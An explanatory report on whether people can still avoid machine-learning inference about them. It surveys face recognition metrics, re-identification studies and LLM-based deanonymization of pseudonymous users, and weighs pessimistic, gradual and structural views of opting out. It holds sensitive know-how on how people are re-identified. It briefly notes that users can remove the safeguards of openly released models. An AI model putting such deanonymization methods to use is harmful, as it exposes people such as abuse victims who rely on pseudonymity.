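# Can individuals still opt out of inference by machine learning systems?

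## What it means to opt out of inference

Inference here means deriving a fact about a person that they had not disclosed and no one had recorded. Machine learning systems, which are programs that pick up statistical patterns from examples, can estimate someone's age from a photograph, or their occupation or home region from a few pages of ordinary prose. Companies use inference to choose advertisements, price loans and screen job applicants. Police forces use related methods to identify people by their faces.

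Opting out of inference means keeping machine learning systems from deriving facts about oneself, or from tying those facts to one's name. Some people have pressing reasons to try, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and others just dislike being sorted into categories. The usual precautions, such as paying in cash, covering the face and writing under another name, are older than computers. They were suited to observers who needed a document or a clear view of a face to identify someone. Machine learning makes far more use of indirect data, which do not name a person but carry information about them, such as places visited, gait or word choice.

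Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe AI inference as the production of new information from old and list many everyday cases. Smart televisions take screenshots every few milliseconds to work out viewing habits. Software scores recorded job interviews for employability, and fitness trackers estimate sleep quality from heart rate and body temperature. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also warn against concluding from such cases that AI can infer "everything from everything"; a program that outputs an employability score has not necessarily measured employability.

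### Collection and inference, identification and profiling

Collection is the gathering and storing of data, and it can happen without inference. A phone call that is recorded but that nobody has time to play has only been collected. Using recorded calls to list the callers who seem to be looking for a new job is inference. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* (2025) that the need for human listeners always limited mass spying, and that software that summarises and sorts conversations is about to remove that limit.

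An organization can also profit from inferences about someone without collecting any data from them itself. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone tells a chatbot that they have terminal cancer and later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI system has access to the chatbot's underlying model or memory, rates the applicant a high mortality risk and recommends refusal. The applicant never told the insurer about the cancer, and none of the insurer's employees opened the chat. The example assumes a link between the chatbot and the insurer, but given that link, leaving the cancer off the insurance form would not have protected the applicant.

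In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can infer from what an ordinary phone app collects. They built an app, installed by 465 American adults, that asked for permissions popular social media apps commonly request (contacts, calendar, location, photos). It uploaded only the current location and ten of the photos. Open-weight language models then produced five inferences about each owner. A model concluded from organisation names in one contact list that the owner was probably a member of the Mormon church. It suggested a possible pregnancy based on a calendar entry for an ultrasound.

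The owners rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% inaccurate to some degree. Some of the accurate inferences were easy to make, since a guess that someone owns a suburban home and earns a moderate to high income fits many people. Others were much more specific, including one that named the owner's ADHD medication. Radway and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they used off-the-shelf models and allowed three minutes of computing per batch. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of inference so far. It accounted for 5.8% of the published privacy work that *Position* (2025) surveyed.

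Identification means working out which person a record, image, signal or text belongs to. It is distinct from profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, whether or not anyone knows the person's name. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives an example of each without the other. At some American airports, a camera photographs a traveller and software searches a database of passport and similar photos for the same face. This identifies the traveller but need not involve any judgement about their character or habits. Facial analysis software estimates the age or sex of whoever stands in front of the camera without attaching a name. A passer-by can hardly tell which is in use, because vendors sometimes sell facial analysis as facial recognition and some products do both.

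Re-identification means identifying people in data after their names and other direct identifiers have been removed. If a hospital releases patient records without names, an outsider might still link one of them to a neighbour. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that an outsider may not need the record. If everyone in a model's training data is known to share an illness, proving that a person's data were in the set reveals that they have it, even if the data don't mention the illness.

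### Practical obscurity

Much of everyday privacy has depended on how hard it was to gather information about people. Facts about a person were scattered across shops, archives and other people's memories, and collecting them took more work than almost anyone would do. The protection that this scattering gives is called practical obscurity.

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1989 from the government's side in a dispute over FBI files. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had requested the rap sheet, or criminal record summary, of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime. They asked only for information that was already public record. The Court refused, citing a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. It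 wrote that the privacy interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*.

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) applied the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity*. They argue that online information is obscure when unintended recipients are unlikely to discover or understand it, and that users rely on this obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy. This protection weakens when information becomes easier to search and combine, even if nobody records any new facts.

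### Three ways of opting out

Suppose a woman named Ruth would rather not be recognised today. She leaves her phone at home, pays in cash, and wears a cap and a mask. In the evening, she writes about her day on a public forum under a pseudonym.

When Ruth leaves her phone in a kitchen drawer and pays in cash, she is practising abstention, which means opting out by not producing data. Her phone doesn't record her route across town, and her purchases don't appear on a card statement. Her cap, mask and pseudonym are forms of concealment. She can't avoid showing her face on the street or her writing on a forum, so she hides or distorts the data she does produce. Concealment includes obfuscation, which means adding false or ambiguous data to make the true data harder to use. Ruth would be using obfuscation if she asked a friend to carry her phone around another part of town.

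She has not tried refusal by legal right, which means telling a company or public body not to collect, keep or draw conclusions from certain data, in a place where the law requires it to comply. The "right to be forgotten" in European Union law is a familiar example.

Ruth can abstain without anyone's permission, but she loses whatever the phone would have done for her and has no say over the data other people produce about her. Concealment requires her to give up less, but it fails once a system can get around the disguise. If she had a legal right to refuse, she could keep using her phone and bank card and leave her face uncovered, but she would have to trust an organisation whose computers she cannot inspect.

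Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, doubts that the usual advice offers a real choice. A user may turn off location in a social media app but leave it on for a ride-hailing app, and a company can use data from the second to fill the gap in the first. Giving up the smartphone altogether forces a choice between privacy and staying in touch with one's community. Schneier says more bluntly of commercial surveillance that there is "no reasonable way for us to opt out of it". Neither offers measurements, but researchers can test whether a particular precaution defeats a particular system.

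### How a recognition system works

Recognition systems share a basic design, whether the input is a face, a recording of someone walking or a piece of prose. The software turns the input into a list of numbers, compares that list with those it holds for known people (the gallery), and accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the steps for faces. A detector finds the face and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels on a side, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many photos of many people so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates despite changes in light, pose or age. Code then measures the distance between two templates and reports a similarity score. The score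 is not a probability, and a "strong" match has no universal meaning because developers use different scales, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 19,000. In stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits, the numbers might instead record how often a writer uses certain common words or punctuation marks.

Identification is harder when the person may not be in the gallery. In closed-set identification, the person is certain to be there, so the system only has to choose the nearest entry. In open-world identification, such as on streets and internet forums, the person may be missing, so the system must also be able to return no match. According to the National Academies, people who are missing from the gallery are the primary source of false matches.

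A hypothetical shop illustrates the usual measures. It keeps a gallery of 100 banned customers, with one photo of each. In one week, 1,000 people come in, 10 of whom are banned.

- **Rank-1 accuracy** is the share of trials in which the system's first choice from the gallery is the right person. If the shop ran only the 10 banned visitors through the system and the first choice was right for 9, rank-1 accuracy would be 90%.
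- **Precision** is the share of the system's identifications that are right. Suppose that, with a threshold in place, the system flags 12 of the 1,000 visitors, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 8 in 12, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of all targets that the system correctly identifies: here 8 in 10, or 80%. The other two banned visitors scored below the threshold.
- **False match rate** is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The system made 100,000 comparisons, all but 10 of them between different people, and 4 of those came out as matches. The rate is 0.004%.

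The shop could truthfully quote an error rate of four in a hundred thousand even if a third of the customers its guards stopped had never been banned, because banned customers are such a small share of its visitors.

Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but misses more people who are in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the face search software behind the UK's Police National Database, using a gallery of about 180,000 images. When everyone searched for was in the gallery and no threshold was set, the software's first choice was right in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers also searched for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.90, the software never returned a wrong person in these searches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery. At 0.80, it found 99.0% of them and returned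 a wrong person in 2.7% of the searches for absent people. At 0.70, those figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The wrong-return percentages count whole searches, each against the full gallery, so they are much higher than a false match rate. At 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04% of searches for absent white subjects and 5.5% of searches for absent Black subjects.

Most of those photos were sharp and well posed. According to the National Academies, accuracy falls steeply when the subject does not cooperate and the camera is badly placed. The National Academies also report that criminal investigators usually set no match threshold, so their software returns a ranked list of lookalikes whether or not the person is in the gallery. A human reviewer then has to decide whether any of them is a match.

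### Who might be looking

Ruth's precautions are worth more against some observers than others, because different observers can get hold of different data.

An acquaintance or stalker who knows Ruth does not need a gallery, because they may recognise her coat, her walk or a turn of phrase on the forum, and can question her friends. Such a person used to lack reach, but data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, now provide it. The legal article *Brokering Safety* describes abusers who find a victim's details with one search and a few dollars.

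A shop can collect data through its cameras, till and loyalty scheme. If Ruth pays cash and doesn't use a loyalty card, her name stays off the purchase, but the camera still records a masked woman buying particular goods at a particular minute. If the shop uses face recognition, its own gallery of known faces is probably short, like the lists of card sharps that casinos keep.

Platforms and brokers can see much more. A platform holds what its users type, upload and permit it to read, while brokers buy data from apps and copy public records. Radway and colleagues describe Gravy Analytics, a location data company that the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned in 2024 for collecting and selling people's movements even where they had not consented. Its data covered roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. Hackers stole terabytes of the company's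 data the following year. Ruth's phone adds little to such a file while it sits in a drawer today, but that does not erase the data collected in earlier years.

Police forces have official photographs, cameras in public places and the power to demand records from companies. Live face recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist, so it can name Ruth only if she is on the list. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. But officers can later search the footage they keep against a far larger gallery.

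An intelligence agency may be able to use all of these sources, as well as wiretaps and spyware. It can also search stored data without a suspect in mind. One of Schneier's examples is a search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, were switched off, and were switched on again an hour later while moving apart, a likely sign of a secret meeting. That search would not find Ruth's phone, which stayed on in its drawer all day.

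## Three answers and the points on which they part

People who study surveillance disagree about whether Ruth gains anything by leaving her phone in a drawer. Some think people can no longer opt out, because machines now easily do what used to take skilled investigators. Digital rights groups that teach self-protection reply that precautions still help to some degree. Several legal scholars think individual choice is the wrong tool, since what a company can infer about Ruth depends heavily on data about other people. This report calls these the pessimistic, gradual and structural views.

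### The pessimistic view: opting out is over

1. Practical obscurity protected most people, because investigating them cost too much. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, write that working out who was behind a pseudonym took either neatly structured data or a great deal of manual work, which skilled investigators saved for high-value targets. Schneier describes the physical equivalent. Before the internet, putting someone under surveillance meant following them around and noting where they went, what they bought and whom they talked to.

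2. Machines have removed that cost. Lermen and colleagues do not think that language models need to notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. The models use the same clues for much less money, so an observer no longer has to be choosy about whom to investigate. Schneier adds that stored data allow surveillance "backwards in time". A detective hired today can't follow Ruth through last March, but a company that kept the records can look up where she went.

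3. People cannot suppress the traces that remain. Schneier, in *We’re Banning Facial Recognition. We’re Missing the Point* (2020), lists other ways to recognise someone: gait, heartbeat, number plate, credit card, and the unique hardware number that a smartphone broadcasts. If a city bans face recognition, surveillance systems can switch to phones. Staying nameless doesn't help much either, because a shop can follow an unnamed visitor from week to week and attach a name the first time she pays by card. Online, the traces are the conversation itself. The details that give people away are, as Lermen and colleagues point out, what makes online communities worthwhile.

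Lermen and colleagues conclude that a pseudonym offers no meaningful protection, which follows if all three premises hold. They also doubt that AI companies can block this use of their models, because deanonymization consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks innocent. In a blog post also titled *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen adds that nobody monitors how openly released models are used, and that users can remove the models' safeguards.

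The argument from cost is persuasive, and it explains how an old precaution can stop working even though nobody has discovered a new kind of clue. But cheaper investigation only endangers people who have left clues. The pessimists' case therefore depends mostly on the claim that people can't help leaving them, and they are less firm about this than their conclusions suggest. Lermen tells pseudonymous users that each specific fact they share, such as a city, a job or a niche hobby, narrows down who they could be. That advice would be pointless if withholding facts made no difference. Schneier also makes an exception for one of Ruth's precautions. He writes in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), on the site Schneier on Security, that computers have long let data collectors monitor people's spending "unless we use cash".

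The list of substitutes for the face has a similar gap. Schneier conceded in 2020 that no comprehensive database of gaits or heartbeats existed. Without one, a system might use Ruth's walk to follow her from one camera to the next, but it couldn't name her. He thinks this matters little, since a company can treat a person differently without knowing her name. That is a fair point about profiling, but it is less convincing for someone whose only aim is to keep a former partner from finding out where she lives.

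### The gradual view: opting out still works by degrees

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that defends digital privacy, teaches threat modelling, the security engineers' term for deciding whom to guard against before choosing tools. Most of this case comes from the EFF's guides, and some of the rest comes from the pessimists' caveats.

1. Safety is always relative to a particular observer. EFF's definition of a threat model starts from the admission that nobody can protect themselves against every adversary. In *Your Security Plan*, EFF has readers ask what they want to protect and from whom, how bad failure would be, how likely the threat is, how much trouble they will accept, and who their allies are. It separates what an observer could do from what the observer is likely to do. A mobile phone company has all of its customers' call records, but the risk that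 it will post them online to ruin someone's reputation is low.

2. Laboratory accuracy overstates field accuracy. Researchers can only score a system on people whose identities they know, and such people tend to be easier to find than people in hiding. Lermen and colleagues say this about their own tests. Some of their subjects had openly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they may never have cared much about anonymity. In other tests the researchers split one person's posts into two sets, which naturally resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Face recognition has the same weakness, as the National Academies' findings on uncooperative subjects show.

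3. Each withheld fact helps. In a series of daily tips from October 2025, EFF explains that disabling a phone's advertising identifier breaks the chain that links its location at one moment to its location at the next. Someone with a sensitive errand can carry a separate, nearly empty phone, which may still give off data but tells only part of the story. Withholding also pays off over time. In an essay against "privacy nihilism", the feeling that nothing can be done, EFF argues that people's lives and tastes change, so a company that stops receiving data is left with an ageing picture. Biometric data are the exception it names.

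4. One person's precautions protect others. When only journalists and activists use encrypted messengers, EFF writes, a repressive government can ban the software more easily, and anyone who has it installed is easier to pick out as a journalist or an activist. Ordinary users who have nothing particular to hide provide cover.

The gradual view has a lower standard for success. A precaution is worth taking if it makes observation require more effort or money, or makes a person less likely to be found, even if it wouldn't defeat an intelligence agency. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation on similar grounds, as a way of making things "marginally harder for an adversary".

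Laboratory results probably overstate the danger, but by an unknown amount. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may exaggerate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real life, because a well-calibrated system declines to answer when the evidence is thin. If they are right, careful users will escape identification more often than the tests suggest, but the system won't misidentify people more often. Either point is hard to check, because a researcher who tries to identify people in hiding has no list of correct answers to compare with.

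Part of EFF's evidence of progress is the spread of encryption to about 90% of web page visits by 2021, which addresses a different problem. Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading a page on its way to the visitor, but the website still receives whatever the visitor types and can draw inferences from it. Encryption also spread mainly because engineers and website owners changed the default, and visitors had to do very little. EFF acknowledges that it would prefer better defaults to its own list of privacy tasks for individuals. Some of those tasks never end because data brokers keep collecting data, so a person who has had her details deleted may have to ask again.

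Threat modelling is also difficult because it requires Ruth to know who her observers are and roughly what they can do. She can work this out for a nosy neighbour, but hardly for a company she has never heard of that buys her data three years from now.

### The structural view: individual choice is the wrong instrument

1. Nobody can manage their own data at the necessary scale. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, uses "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach, which gives people a set of rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with them one by one, Solove argues. Harm often comes from the combination of facts that different organisations gathered over years, so no single disclosure looks dangerous when a person agrees to it. In a later article, Solove (2021)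 calls managing one's privacy a "never-ending project that does not scale".

2. Other people's disclosures reveal facts about those who disclose nothing. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, sort the ways in which this happens into three kinds, according to whether an observer exploits a person's ties to others, similarities to them or differences from them.

3. The most powerful technology companies collect data chiefly to learn about populations. According to Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, they want to know how people relate to one another, and they can apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features, including people who never supplied any data. One user's consent therefore has consequences for many people whom nobody asked.

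In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) conclude that law should restrain organisations directly. They contrast an "Individual Control Model", which tries to empower people to control their data, with a "Societal Structure Model", which limits what organisations may collect, use and disclose. They would hold companies to duties like those of trustees and other fiduciaries, who may not act against the interests of the people who rely on them.

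Barocas and Levy call the person who discloses information Alice and the person affected Bob, and Natalie Ram keeps these names in her 2022 Jotwell review of their article. In one of their categories, dependencies based on ties, Alice may pass on information about Bob, or a police officer's body camera may film Bob while the officer is talking to Alice. An investigator who knows who Alice is may also use Bob's connection to her to identify him, or treat that connection as a reason to put him under surveillance as well.

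In a dependency based on similarity, Alice and Bob don't need to have met. For example, an insurer sets Bob's premium using the records of people who resemble him. They may share his age or sex, or a pattern of behaviour that no one would think of as defining a group. If the resemblance is a pattern of this kind, Bob and the others are unlikely to organise against the practice, because they don't know they have anything in common.

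Dependencies based on difference are the most awkward for anyone trying to opt out. If most people in a set of records behave normally, anyone who doesn't becomes conspicuous. If most applicants hand over a document, an applicant who refuses seems to have something to hide. Ram cites the US National Security Agency, which treated encryption alone as grounds for keeping a message. Barocas and Levy observe that Bob's efforts to protect himself may "make him stand out even more".

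EFF's remark about journalists and encrypted messengers describes the same mechanism. Like Barocas and Levy, EFF holds that a precaution is safer when many people take it, and it concludes that more people should. Barocas and Levy doubt that enough people will, because most don't realise how their disclosures affect others and some have no choice about disclosing. They would therefore prefer to restrict mass collection.

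Solove and Hartzog also claim that human nature would lead people to hand back control of their data even if they had it, much as the officer in Kafka's story *In the Penal Colony* climbs into his own execution machine. This is the weakest part of their case. Kafka's story is not evidence of how people treat their data, and the unpublished study they cite found only that people often blame themselves when others use their data in unwelcome ways. The problems of scale and of other people's data would remain even if everyone were sensible and determined.

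Solove and Hartzog also go too far when they argue that, because AI decisions about a person rest on data about other people, control over one's own data is "plainly inapposite". An insurer can find from other people's data alone that drivers of a certain age in a certain district make more claims, but to apply that pattern to Ruth, it still has to learn her age and district. If it knew nothing about her, it could only treat her as an average customer or as someone who was hiding something. The minimum it needs to know has to be measured, and will differ between guessing her income and guessing her politics.

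The structural view has a strong form, that Ruth's precautions are futile, and a modest form, that they may help her but no society should rely on them. Solove was close to the modest form in 2013, when he wrote that people can manage their privacy "only selectively". EFF could accept the modest form too, since it campaigns for privacy laws as well as teaching precautions. Schneier also wants new rules. The three camps agree more about what governments should do than about what Ruth can do in the meantime.

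### Questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between pessimists and gradualists is about how well systems perform against people who are trying to hide. A good test would be an open-world search for people who had been careful about what they revealed. If cheap systems still identified many of them with few mistakes, the pessimists would be right about most observers, because anyone with a grudge could afford the search. If the systems succeeded mainly with people who had mentioned an employer and a home town, the gradualist view would become more plausible.

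Even a strong system may need a certain amount of information about a person to identify them. Suppose Ruth removes half the personal details from her forum posts. On the gradual view, her chance of being identified should fall noticeably, and fall again if she removes half of what is left. A pessimist would expect it to stay high until she had removed almost everything. Experiments that vary how much information a system receives about each person can show which view is closer to the truth, and would give Ruth some idea of when removing more is no longer worth the effort.

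It also matters whether an observer who loses one trace can replace it with another. Schneier assumes they can. Covering the face would achieve little if cameras could recognise a masked woman by her walk about as reliably as by her bare face, against a gallery of similar size. But if the substitutes worked only over short periods, or only for a few people whose walks someone had already recorded, the mask would still protect her against most observers.

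The structural view depends mainly on whether predictions about a person that use only data about her friends, relatives and people like her are as accurate as predictions that use her own data. If they are nearly as accurate, withholding her data is largely useless, however strict she is about it. If they are little better than a guess based on her age, sex and town, withholding it still gives her some protection. The result may vary by trait and by the kind of data used, since a relative's DNA profile is a very different source from a friend's taste in films.

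Precautions might also do harm by attracting attention, depending on whether observers can detect them and how common they are. Evidence that companies or police treat people without phones, or people who use encryption, as suspicious would support Barocas and Levy. If such habits were too common to arouse suspicion, EFF's advice to join the crowd would look sound.

### Questions of value

Experiments can't settle some of the disagreement, such as whether an option that requires great sacrifice is an option at all. Kane calls doing without a smartphone a false choice. Brunton and Nissenbaum describe data collection in democratic countries as "theoretically voluntary", and mention higher grocery prices and lost access to credit among the consequences of refusing. Researchers can measure such losses, but not how much a person should have to give up to be left alone. Schneier makes that judgement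 when he denies that there is a *reasonable* way to opt out. A gradualist can agree with him about the sacrifice and still think that some people will want to make it.

The camps also differ over what is wrong with unwanted inference. Suppose an insurer charges Ruth more because people in her district make more claims. It has learned nothing intimate about her, and she may have given it her address willingly. If profiling is wrong because people lose control over facts about themselves, it is hard to say how the insurer wronged her. Viljoen argues that it is also wrong for data to create or deepen social inequality, and on that account the premium may be objectionable even though it exposed no secret. Anyone who accepts this account has a reason to favour the structural view however well disguises work, because the rest of Ruth's district would still pay more even if she hid perfectly.

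The answers also differ on who gets to decide. A rule that forbids a kind of data collection also binds people who would gladly have agreed to it. Solove treats this as a dilemma, because consent often means little but paternalistic rules deny people the choice even more directly. A similar conflict arises between Alice, who wants to talk about her own life, and Bob, whom her stories expose. According to Jotwell's review, Barocas and Levy do not want to make Alice responsible for weighing Bob's interests every time she discloses something, because people manage even their own interests badly. Viljoen would settle such conflicts through democratic institutions. Those who value privacy mainly because it lets people decide for themselves may prefer to leave the choice with Alice and Bob, even if Bob's precautions work poorly.

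## How few facts single out one person

Whether Ruth gains anything by keeping a fact to herself depends on how far that fact narrows down who she could be. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, two bits leave a quarter of them, and ten bits leave about one in a thousand.

According to an EFF primer, learning a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population yields log₂(1/*p*) bits of identifying information, so rarer facts yield more. Sex yields about 1 bit, and a birthday without the year yields 8.5. By EFF's figures, 21,733 people lived in the US postcode 90210, in Beverly Hills, in 2007, and 452 lived in Louisville's 40203. Measured against the world's population, living in the Beverly Hills postcode yielded 18.2 bits and living in the Louisville one yielded 23.8. Picking one person out of everyone on Earth took just under 33 bits.

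Bits add up only if the facts are independent, meaning that one doesn't help to predict the other. Someone who knows Ruth's birthday learns nothing more from her star sign. Someone who knows only that she was born in December gains 1.6 bits from hearing that she is a Capricorn, instead of the 3.6 bits a star sign normally provides.

### Postcode, birth date and sex

The United States had about 281 million residents in 2000, slightly more than 2²⁸, so about 28 bits were enough to pick out one of them. The census divided the country into 33,233 ZIP code areas, so a ZIP code provides up to 15.0 bits. A 76-year lifespan contains 27,740 possible birth dates, so a birth date provides up to 14.8 bits. Sex adds 1 bit, bringing the total to up to about 31 bits, compared with the 28 needed. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a slightly lower total of 29.7.

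Either total exceeds 28, but that doesn't make everyone unique. Even if Americans were spread evenly over all 1.8 billion combinations, about 14% would share theirs with someone by chance, for the same reason that two pupils in a class often share a birthday. In reality, they are spread unevenly. In 2000, one ZIP code in the university town of College Station, Texas, had about 3,700 women aged 19, or roughly ten for every birthday. Thinly populated areas can't offset such crowding, because the share of people who are unique there can't exceed 100%.

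*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that ZIP code, sex and full birth date probably singled out 87% of Americans, which is the best-known figure. Sweeney used 1990 census counts of the people in each ZIP code, divided into age bands. The band from 19 to 24, for example, allows 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex (365 days, six years, two sexes). If a ZIP code had 4,380 people or fewer in that band, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise none of them.

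This rule is crude because, while some people must share a combination if there are more people than combinations, some may still share one if there are fewer. If 4,380 people were assigned at random to 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would be alone in theirs.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with the 2000 census, which gave the number of people of each sex and single year of age in every ZIP code area. If births fall evenly over the year, as Golle assumed, a woman who shares her ZIP code and birth year with *n* − 1 other women has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the only one with her birthday. In a group of 100 women the chance is 76%, and in a group of 250 it is about half. Over the whole country, an estimated 63% of people were unique. Golle's figure for 1990 was 61%, so the ten years between the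 censuses do not explain the gap between the two studies. Golle speculated that the coarser 1990 data were partly responsible. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably also contributed.

The lower figure still describes most of the population, and Sweeney had already shown that hospital records without names could be traced to a person. Many American states collected such records, which listed patients' ZIP code, birth date and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which contained the same three facts along with names and addresses. Sweeney matched the list to the hospital records and found the medical record of William Weld, who had been the state's governor.

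### Film ratings, phone records and fifteen attributes

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how much an acquaintance would have to know about a subscriber to find their record. Picking out one record takes about 19 bits of information. Their program scored every record by how well it fitted the known ratings and dates, and gave more weight to obscure films than to hits. It accepted the best record only if its score beat the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

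Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for 68%. Without dates, the program singled out 84% of subscribers from eight ratings, six of them correct, as long as the films were outside the 500 most rated. Ninety percent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

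In these trials the researchers took the known ratings from the Netflix records. They also ran a small test with outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. The program matched two of them to Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. One of these users had privately rated films about politics, religion and homosexuality. Narayanan and Shmatikov present the test as a proof of concept, and it does not show how many IMDb users an attacker could identify.

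Location records are at least as distinctive. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. The researchers drew the points at random from each person's record, so home and work did not have to be among them. An observer might get such points from geotagged posts or by seeing someone make a call. Later studies found similar patterns in card payment records.

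Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They apply the same figure to Americans in general. The figure is an estimate from a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each value is and which values tend to go together. The model then estimates the probability *p* that a random person has a given combination of values. In a population of *n*, the chance that nobody else shares a person's combination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

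### Being unique and being found

Critics of this research rarely dispute the arithmetic. *33 bits nonsense* (2011), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts the basic idea of counting bits but objects to what privacy advocates conclude from it. A more technical objection is that being unique in a sample does not prove that someone is unique in the population. Rocher and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, with names removed. John Doe's employer finds exactly one record that matches Doe's sex, ZIP code, birth date and breast cancer, and learns from it that a recent treatment failed. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out, or to some other Californian.

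The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how likely the alternative is. Rocher and colleagues trained their model on 1% samples of populations whose full records they held, and checked its predictions against those records. When the model gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique in the whole population, it was wrong about 5% of the time on American census data, and just under 7% on average across five datasets. An employer who used such a model would know which matches to trust. The three facts gave Weld a 58% chance of being unique. The chance that Sweeney had the right man was higher, at 77%, because a guess between two people is still right half the time. If the hospital record had also listed the number of his children (five), the chance would have risen to 99.8%.

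Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the objection more directly. They deleted the target's record from the Netflix data and ran the program again. With high probability, it reported that the target was not in the data, rather than wrongly matching them to someone similar.

Khaled El Emam, a researcher on health data, argued that the figures for phone location came from small datasets. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how uniqueness fell as they enlarged a sample of phone records. Four points still singled out 98% of people in a sample of one million, and their model estimated 93% for 60 million. They also proved that the curve flattens as the population grows, which let them use a straight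 line as a lower bound. That bound was 22% for four points and 87% for five.

El Emam's method amounts to assuming that everyone in the large dataset is either unique or matches exactly one other person. Farzanehfar and colleagues used it on a sample of 200,000 to estimate what share of a million people would be unique given two points. The estimate was 30%, but the measured value was about 70%.

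The critics' best point is that someone who is unique in a nameless dataset can be found only by an observer who has the same facts attached to a name. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney named 241 of them (42%), and 97% of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls this work important but denies that it discredits the removal of identifying details in general. If Golle's 63% holds for these volunteers, about 365 of them had a combination of the three facts that nobody else shared, so Sweeney failed to name at least 120 such people. They were presumably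 missing from those records, while others who stayed nameless may have shared their facts with someone else.

The gap is wider for location data. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of seven attack algorithms, the best of which re-identified about 20% of people. In another experiment, John Krumm tried to work out drivers' home addresses from two months of their movements and look up their names in the white pages. The best method named 9 of 172 drivers. The 95% figure assumes the observer's four points match the records exactly. Points from another source may be slightly wrong or fall at times when the phone recorded nothing.

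### How accuracy falls as the population grows

Researchers usually test identification on hundreds or thousands of people, while an observer may have to search among millions. The simple bit-counting rule poorly predicts how identification changes between those scales, because it treats all combinations of facts as equally common. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) offer a better rule in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*.

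The predicted measure, called correctness, is the share of people whom a technique matches to the right entry. If four people have identical facts, a guess has a one in four chance of being right for each of them, and correctness is the average of these chances over the gallery. For software that compares faces or writing, correctness is the same as rank-1 accuracy, and both assume that the person is in the gallery.

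The formula has two adjustable numbers. One is entropy, the average number of bits that the technique gets from a person. The other is tail complexity, which describes how unevenly those bits are distributed. An average of 40 bits might mean that nearly everyone yields about 40, or that many people yield far fewer and are easy to confuse while others yield far more than is needed to identify them. In the researchers' world population of 7.53 billion, a technique that averages 40 bits correctly identifies 99% of people when the tail is thin and 45% when it is heavy.

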